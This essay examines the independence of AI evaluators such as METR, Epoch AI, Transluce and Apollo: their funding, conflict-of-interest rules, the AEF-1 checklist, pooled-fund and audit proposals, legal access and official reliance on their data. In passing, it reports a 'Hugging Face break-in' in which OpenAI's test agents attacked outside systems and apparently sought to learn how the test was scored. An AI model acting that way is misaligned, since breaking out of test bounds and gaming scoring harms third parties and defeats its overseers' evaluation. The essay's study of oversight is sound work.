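| METR | Refuses money; accepts free tokens | Refuses | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
| Epoch AI | Accepts fees at or above consultants' rates | No rule on its funding page | No rule on its funding page |
| Apollo Research | Asks for market rates, whatever the result | Not covered in its published norms | Excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company |
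| Transluce | Allows fees and discloses them | Accepts and publishes the share | Excludes anyone who works for the company or has a significant financial interest in it |

Apollo has a reason to want repeat business from the companies it judges. METR doesn't, but it depends on donors, some of whom have invested in those companies. With a fee, readers know who paid and for what, whereas a general donation may support every report an organisation writes for years.

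Transluce's disclosure is more informative than METR's in one respect, because METR publishes no such breakdown of its income, though Transluce's 38% looks alarming beside METR's ban. A reader would still need to know how many people gave the money, since one donor who provides 32% of revenue has far more influence than fifty who provide it together. Transluce counts people who worked for a developer when they gave, so the figure leaves out former employees who kept their shares and investors who never worked there.

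Transluce also holds no equity in AI developers or other assets directly tied to their value. Under that rule, Epoch AI could probably still invest part of its reserves in AI developers through a diversified fund, because Transluce's definition of direct equity excludes such funds.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's November essay, people involved in the Forum told him about AEF-1. He replied on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which opens with an invented example. A brother and sister start a company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to found an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no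 specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these ties.

The word "specific" matters because AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts plainly covers the job offer. Bak-Coleman's case is strongest as a criticism of the checklist, since people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and readers who see reassuring answers may not check for other conflicts.

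He also objects that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is roughly one page. That comparison is unfair because AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. His criticism of its 39 references is stronger. He says they deal almost entirely with AI, although researchers have studied conflicts of interest in medicine for decades.

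#### Past work and job offers

AEF-1's employment question covers only current employment. PNAS, a general science journal, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and Bak-Coleman points to a similar rule at the medical journal JAMA. He gives three examples of ties that AEF-1's question would miss, some stronger than others.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. He writes that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct because the evaluator did not work for Anthropic. The question did not cover job talks, but METR disclosed them in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. The report also disclosed the declined offer and the second reviewer.

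METR's account of a declined job offer and a second reviewer doesn't show that it handled the conflict as strictly as an accounting firm would have to. Under the US accounting profession's code, someone with a job offer from a client must report it and leave the engagement until they have rejected the offer or stopped seeking the job. The steps METR describes are close to this, but if the person kept working on the assessment while the offer was open, METR relied on review where accountants would have removed the person.

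The second example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of this in the report's AEF-1 checklist. METR was not hiding the connection, since it had announced Cunningham's arrival in a public progress report months earlier, but the risk report itself did not disclose it. A US audit firm must keep a former employee of the client off any audit covering the period when that person worked there. A similar rule would have let Cunningham take part, because the risk assessment took place in February and March 2026, after he had left OpenAI. The PNAS rule, however, would have required disclosure.

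The strongest of the three examples involves Transluce. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to its published safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model's behaviour on mental health. The subjects differ, so he wasn't evaluating his own work, but he had helped with OpenAI's account of a model that he then judged as an outsider. Transluce's recusal rule covers people who work for a developer but not those who used to.

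#### Competitors' stakes

AEF-1 prohibits only the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking this rule, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman compares this with the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, which treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant. Panel members with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

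Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in its $50 million funding round in April 2025, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, on 16 November 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). He acknowledges that nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the stake. If Anthropic does either, readers should be more suspicious of harsh findings about OpenAI than of gentle ones, the reverse of the usual worry about captured evaluators. OpenAI chose Goodfire even though it has the most to fear from such a bias.

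#### Family, friends and donors

AEF-1's equity question covers shares held directly by an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependant. US audit rules cover much the same relatives for most shareholdings, but for jobs at a client they also cover parents, siblings and adult children. The equity question would not have picked up a marriage such as the one between a lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in and a new OpenAI board member, because a board seat is not a shareholding. Friendship is hard to write into any rule, and audit rules leave it mostly to the general test of what a reasonable investor would think. METR has publicly acknowledged its staff's friendships, which AEF-1's specific questions did not require.

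Bak-Coleman's last two objections are that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's need for future access and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The first applies to any disclosure rule, because stating a hope for another invitation, as METR has, does not remove that hope.

Donors' stakes are easier to address, because AEF-1 could require evaluators to ask large donors whether they own shares in the tested company and to publish the answer. The answer matters for groups such as Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings.

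### A fund that chooses the evaluator

The most common proposal for removing financial dependence is to have companies pay into a shared fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that meant about $10 million to $50 million from each leading company, roughly what large listed companies pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would have to move on from a company after a set period. The paper cites Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing the company and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

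Koivula and Tlaie recognise that competitors who pool money may run into antitrust law, and they expect independent management to help. A bigger difficulty is that they want the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, to start the fund and its members to provide the first money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the assessors can stop contributing. Shortage of money is also a weaker argument for the fund than it was, since METR raised more in commitments in six months of 2026 than the largest contribution they envisaged from one company. The better argument is that a fund would stop companies from choosing who examines them.

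The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would go further by having one body both accredit and fund evaluators. That body would need its own safeguards because it would have power over every evaluator's income. If it hired from today's small field, its staff would also have the friendships and former employers that critics complain about.

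Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay Accenture to embed evaluators, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

### Grading audits by how much they can prove

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for advanced AI developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It says nobody can yet carry out an audit at the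 third or fourth level.

The levels would help readers avoid mistaking a limited review for a full audit. METR's November assessment relied on Anthropic's own benchmark tests, and with a label, readers would have seen at once how much of the conclusion depended on the company's honesty.

The proposal would also tighten the rules on independence by requiring disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. The waiting periods would address the gap that Bak-Coleman found, but they conflict with the paper's call to increase the number of auditors rapidly, because many of the people who know how to test an advanced model have recently worked for a company that builds one.

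A label can also create false confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might advertise a first-level result to customers who don't know how little that level proves. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Epoch AI, Transluce and Apollo, who would gain work if governments or customers demanded audits. The paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

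### Access by law

A legal right of access for evaluators would make it harder for companies to punish critical ones by shutting them out. The EU's AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's draft rules on using the Act's access powers, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April, are much broader, covering a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the detail because it would reduce the scope for long legal fights. It argued, citing METR's experience, that tests through an interface alone miss some dangers.

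Voluntary access is often much more limited. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper sets out three levels of access, from querying a model with little background information to examining its inner workings and retraining it. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's November agreements fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September.

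Companies' main objection to wider access is security. Someone with deep access could leak a company's methods or learn how to get around its safeguards, and an evaluator who visits several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Supervising visitors also takes employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have largely solved these problems with measures such as supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts.

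Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone doesn't produce a clear answer. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's data in autumn 2026, yet much of what it saw supported more than one interpretation. A law granting access would also replace one dependence with another, since an evaluator appointed by officials would need those officials for its next appointment. METR already earns a small part of its income from the European AI Office. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a European Commission workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, so the Commission at least recognises that a legal right of entry does not make an evaluator independent.

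### Conditions for embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum proposed its own remedy in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, six days after Altman's pledge. The letter is stricter than AEF-1 in some respects. Under the letter, companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. Companies should also use several evaluators and let them publish disagreements with one another and with company staff. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and be made only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

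Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business because of its commercial partnership with Anthropic. Under the letter's terms, Anthropic would have to choose between keeping Accenture as a partner and using it as an evaluator. The condition on redactions would change less. Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's November report because the evidence could help other developers accelerate, and a company could present that reason as a matter of intellectual property or public safety.

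The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report and safeguards against hostile lawsuits. Neither guarantees that the company will invite a critic back, so the letter only partly addresses Bak-Coleman's point about future access.

More than a hundred people signed, all in a personal capacity. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and critics of the industry such as Joy Buolamwini, but also many people who would do the evaluating. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser whom Matheny had hired, signed too. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who once advised Transluce, signed as co-founder of an AI insurance company. The list would make a good sample for Bak-Coleman's map, but its breadth also suggests that people with very different worries about AI can agree on the conditions.

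No one enforces the letter's conditions, though the Forum wants conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, has recommended a way for a professional body for evaluators to do this. The body would check applicants, keep a public list of members, investigate complaints and expel those who broke the rules. Accountants have long had such bodies. An accountant who hides a conflict can lose the right to practise, while an AI evaluator who leaves one off the AEF-1 checklist currently risks little more than public criticism.

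## What the disputes did to the standing of the data

Nobody appears to have measured whether these disputes made officials stop using the organisations' work, either by surveying officials before and after or by comparing citations with those of a similar group that had escaped criticism. The available evidence consists of dated footnotes, contracts, invitations, grants and requests for testing. It shows that governments and companies kept using Epoch AI and METR, but there is much less evidence about RAND.

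The table lists the signs that fall on both sides of each dispute. RAND's dividing line is Senator Cruz's letter of September 2024.

| Organisation and dispute | Sign | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2025 | Government clients | British technology department | Advanced Research and Invention Agency; EU AI Office |
| Epoch AI, January 2025 | AI company clients | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI |
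| Epoch AI, January 2025 | Coefficient Giving grants | $13.2 million in 31 months | $34.6 million in 21 months |
| RAND, September 2024 | Total revenue | $510.7 million (fiscal 2024) | $555.7 million (fiscal 2025) |
| RAND, September 2024 | Open Philanthropy's AI gifts | $29.5 million | $2.5 million |
| METR, September 2026 | Dealings with US officials | Written comments on public consultations | Senate testimony |
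| METR, September 2026 | Work with AI companies | Tests and reviews for several companies | The same, plus a team embedded at Anthropic |

Some of these signs mean more than others. An official gives up nothing by adding a footnote, while a contract takes money from a budget and a company that asks for a test risks a bad score. Epoch AI's grants are the weakest evidence of independence, because the donor that gave so much more after the dispute is the one whose influence critics worry about.

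### Epoch AI's data in White House documents

In January 2026, a year after Epoch AI apologised over FrontierMath, President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers relied on its data in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The council cited Epoch AI's finding that the computing power used to train AI models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and its estimate that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. A footnote referred readers to Epoch AI for other early indicators of AI's effects.

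Three months later a revised version of the paper became *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the White House's Economic Report of the President. Eight of the chapter's charts credit Epoch AI, alone or with another source. The paper and the chapter share so much text that they amount to a single decision to trust Epoch AI. Still, an administration that had repealed the order RAND helped to write was relying on an organisation with the same main AI donor as RAND.

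The data also suited the administration's message. In them, the United States had about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI and 154 of 331 large AI systems, and Chinese developers trained almost all their models on American hardware. A government promising "American AI dominance" had good reason to print those numbers whoever compiled them, so printing them is weaker evidence of trust than accepting a figure that hurt its case would have been.

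The White House did not use FrontierMath in its passage on benchmarks either, and gave a coding test called SWE-bench as its example. The charts therefore suggest that the scandal did not discredit Epoch AI's other work, but they can't show that FrontierMath regained its standing.

Better evidence of FrontierMath's standing comes from its use by researchers and companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read yearly survey, still lists it among its mathematics benchmarks. Stanford isn't a neutral judge, since Epoch AI's client work includes a joint report with the AI Index on the cost of developing AI. Google DeepMind's 2026 test of its "AI co-mathematician" is stronger evidence, because OpenAI's ownership of the problems was well known by then and Google had more to lose from a rigged test than any official did. But a company is also at a disadvantage if it skips a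 benchmark that its competitors advertise.

Anthropic's last listed project with Epoch AI was the small pilot in 2024, but by 2026 it was keeping its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To do that, Anthropic only needed to think the index's method for combining benchmarks was good, not that Epoch AI was independent.

The EU AI Office hired Epoch AI for technical consultations in 2026. This is the clearest sign of official confidence after the dispute, because the office paid for the work and could have hired someone else, but Epoch AI does not publish the subject of the consultations or the fee.

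### METR from public comments to the witness table

Between June 2023 and March 2025, METR answered five calls for comment from US agencies. Anyone may answer such calls, so METR's answers are weak evidence of how officials regarded it. One answer, in October 2024, concerned the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rules for AI developers, which grew out of the section of the executive order that RAND staff had helped to draft.

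At the invitation of senators, METR's president, Chris Painter, appeared on 30 September 2026 before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican, with the Democrat Andy Kim as its senior minority member. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he stressed that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had actually done.

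METR's findings on the Hugging Face break-in supplied much of the factual basis for the Senate hearing. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Painter told senators OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, and that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious goal. In Liu's account, the senators accepted this description of the incident and argued about liability and competition with China.

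Hawley's subcommittee had few other people to ask. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation, so METR's president was the witness with the closest thing to an inside view of events at OpenAI. The subcommittee also heard from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which charges the companies it evaluates, so it does not seem to have chosen witnesses based on their funding. Hawley also wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, so he would welcome a witness with evidence of damage, whatever he thought of METR's donors.

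The September quarrel is too recent for a fair comparison. METR had already raised its $71 million, and contracts signed before the quarrel would not have expired. METR gives no dates for its contract with the EU AI Office, its place on California's Cybersecurity Task Force or its membership of a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency. It still calls the consortium the "AI Safety Institute Consortium", a name from before the Trump administration renamed the institute, so it probably joined before the change. These roles show that METR had official standing when the quarrel began. They can't show whether it kept that standing because officials weighed the criticism or because nobody reviewed the arrangements.

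Journalists' descriptions of METR have not changed much either. On 1 September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called METR and Redwood Research "independent testing organizations". On 5 November, after weeks of argument about METR's independence, an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News called METR "an independent monitoring group".

### Why RAND is harder to judge

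RAND's dispute was about advice and draft wording. Officials can cite or reject a chart, but they seldom record whether they have stopped asking a think tank for its opinion. Trump's repeal of the 2023 order doesn't show whether officials stopped consulting RAND, because he revoked all of it, including the parts on consumer protection and privacy that nobody attributed to RAND.

RAND's revenue rose by about 9% in the fiscal year after Cruz's letter. But AI is only one of RAND's many subjects, so its total revenue could have risen even if it had lost all its federal AI work.

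Open Philanthropy made only one known AI gift to RAND after the letter. It may have withdrawn because the connection had become a political burden for both sides, or because it considered its work done once RAND had set up its AI centre and training programme. Neither organisation has explained the drop in funding, and other donors more than made up for it.

The White House's 2026 chapter cites "Heim et al." for the figure of 74%, which is based on Epoch AI's data. The team presumably included Lennart Heim, who worked on AI computing at RAND at the time. If so, an administration hostile to the order still used a RAND researcher's work to count chips.

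### Doubts about money and doubts about method

Much of the doubt about METR's best-known figures is unrelated to its donors. METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving the model tasks that take skilled people known or estimated lengths of time, then fitting a curve to its successes and failures. For a task that takes a person t hours, the model's estimated chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

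The method works well while the suite has many tasks longer than the horizon h, and badly once models can do nearly everything in it. Suppose the suite's longest tasks are 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and β is 1. Judging by those tasks alone, a model that solves 8 of them has a horizon of about 11 hours and one that solves 12 has a horizon of 24 hours, so solving four more tasks more than doubles the result.

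METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and mentions a modelling error that METR had corrected. By April the best model had a time horizon of roughly 17 hours, according to the website Globaia, which repeats METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The rate of progress is also disputed. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold in a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised estimates, METR had already noted signs of a faster trend since 2024, but only six data points supported it. For the revision, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and the estimated pace rose sharply. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days, or about sevenfold growth in a year.

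Starting from 17 hours, the figure would grow in a year to about 56 hours at the older rate and about 120 at the newer one, or from a week and a half of work to three weeks. No critic has shown that funding changed a METR figure by nearly that much.

The White House's April 2026 chapter still used the seven-month figure, although METR had already revised it. It also quoted METR's earlier judgement that AI agents could not replace even a remote executive assistant. Officials who had read METR closely enough to worry about its conflicts of interest would probably have noticed the newer estimate.

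*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a post by the blogger foxphilip, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve and not worry whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. This is sound if every horizon is wrong by the same factor, because the doubling time stays the same. But saturation affects the newest models most, and those models do the most to determine whether the trend has recently become steeper.

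These critics of METR's method are different people from the critics of its funding. Bass, SE Gyges and Bak-Coleman based their arguments on shareholdings, friendships and METR's dependence on access. Even if everything Bass wrote about Good Ventures is true, it doesn't show whether the 17-hour figure is right. Foxphilip and *METR Time Horizons* criticize the tasks and data points, but both still trust the measurements enough to draw large conclusions from them. *METR Time Horizons* concludes that AI may match people at most work in about three years.

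FrontierMath also had methodological faults. Corrections after the 2026 audit raised scores across the board, whereas nobody has traced any rise to OpenAI's access. The best models also get nearly full marks on the benchmark, and a test on which they get full marks will soon stop appearing in reports. If officials and researchers cite FrontierMath less in 2027, nobody could attribute the decline to OpenAI's funding.

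### Open data and confidential findings

Anyone can recalculate most of the Epoch AI estimates that governments cite. The computing power used to train a model is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the length of the training run, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. A cluster that can perform 10^20 operations per second and runs for 100 days at 40% of full speed performs about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. A reader who thinks 40% is too high can use 30% instead and get 2.6 × 10^26.

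Redoing the calculation doesn't make the inputs more reliable. According to a note in the White House chapter, Epoch AI had to estimate Google DeepMind's revenue from app use and web traffic. According to another note, Epoch AI's data on computing clusters covered only 10 to 20% of the world total in March 2025. Publishing these weaknesses offers some protection, because officials who rely on the numbers know what could be wrong with them, and critics who suspect bias can look for it in the assumptions.

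METR's work on public models comes close to this. Other groups can run the same models, and METR has released its evaluation platform, which at least one government unit uses, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The Frontier Risk Report depended on confidential access, but even it rested partly on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and public information. One of the benchmarks was MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI. In it, an AI agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Current agents can complete versions that would take a person weeks.

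The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is at the other extreme. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that nothing obliged OpenAI to let outsiders in. The 91-page report caused alarm within hours of its release, though few readers could check any of it. TechSpot noted that the investigation left out the later attack on OpenAI's own computers, earlier incidents in training, and the company's response.

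Hugging Face provided one check by reconstructing, from its own side of the attack, about 17,600 actions the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, TechSpot reported. The reconstruction confirms that the attack was large and happened within the week that METR and Redwood examined. It can't confirm what the agents wrote on their message board, or that they were trying to learn how the test was scored, because only OpenAI held those records.

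Two experts quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams objected that the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in groups like METR, so their objection was to the terms on which METR worked rather than to its competence.

Officials favour open data less clearly than one might expect. An economic report used Epoch AI's public figures in its charts, while METR's confidential findings were central to a Senate hearing. When an investigation concerns a one-time event, senators can't wait for someone to repeat it.

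The value of openness is clearer in the kind of criticism an organisation attracts. Epoch AI published its computing data and FrontierMath in the same years, with the same main donor. It published the assumptions behind the computing data, which stayed in official use. FrontierMath had private problems and a hidden sponsor, and Epoch AI had to apologise for it. The main donor can't explain the difference because it supported both projects, but they also had very different audiences, and this is only one pair of cases.

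Published and confidential evidence sometimes give similar results. Mowshowitz's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration using published data was only slightly below the one that included unreleased models.

### Party and role

Trust in METR does not divide neatly by party. In April 2026 Painter was a guest on the podcast of American Compass, a conservative think tank, in the episode *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter*. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that five months later Sanders, a socialist, invited Ajeya Cotra, then at METR, to brief senators of both parties in private alongside the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark.

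The sharpest division at the September hearing cut across party lines, and METR's evidence was useful to both sides. Joni Ernst, a Republican, warned that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared the worry. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents operate unchecked when it restricts the internet so heavily.

RAND's critics in the Senate were mostly one Republican and his staff, and RAND had helped with a Democratic president's order. An adviser that drafts rules for an administration becomes part of that administration's record. METR and Epoch AI mostly supply measurements that either party can use, and neither has played a similar role in a contested order.

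METR's standing seems to depend more on its role than on which party is in power. In April the White House used METR's chart. By autumn, after Amodei had proposed that groups like METR check whether companies kept their promises, some people in the White House doubted that existing evaluators were independent enough. The shift may also reflect different officials or the quarrel over donors, which had begun in between. But bias at METR would pose a much greater risk to a company it judged, or a government that relied on its verdict, than to someone reading its chart.

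Some members of Congress wanted official control over who could be an evaluator even before the criticism of METR's donors. Within days of OpenAI's first account of the break-in, six House members from both parties proposed a bill under which developers of the most powerful models would undergo independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to a news report published by the Office of Rep. Lieu. The bill suggests that an evaluator's own assurance of independence would not be enough for this job.

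### When officials have no substitute

Continued use of Epoch AI's data is weak evidence of trust in it if nobody else supplies the numbers, and the obvious alternatives often have ties to Epoch AI. For its chart of large AI systems by country, the White House cited Epoch AI and Our World in Data, a research site at Oxford that republishes Epoch AI's figures. The White House's other main source, the AI Index, has worked with Epoch AI. An official who wanted to avoid Epoch AI would have to give up much of what is known about training costs and computing power.

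Britain has gone furthest towards a substitute for these groups' data. Its AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023 and published its own trends in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In cybersecurity, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over a tenth in early 2024.

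Eight months is close to METR's original seven, although the institute measured different abilities on different tasks. The institute is a government laboratory with no stake in Anthropic's share price, so its finding supports METR's trend better than any number of citations could. The support is not completely independent, because the institute partners with METR and helps fund it. The institute also needs AI companies' cooperation to test models before release.
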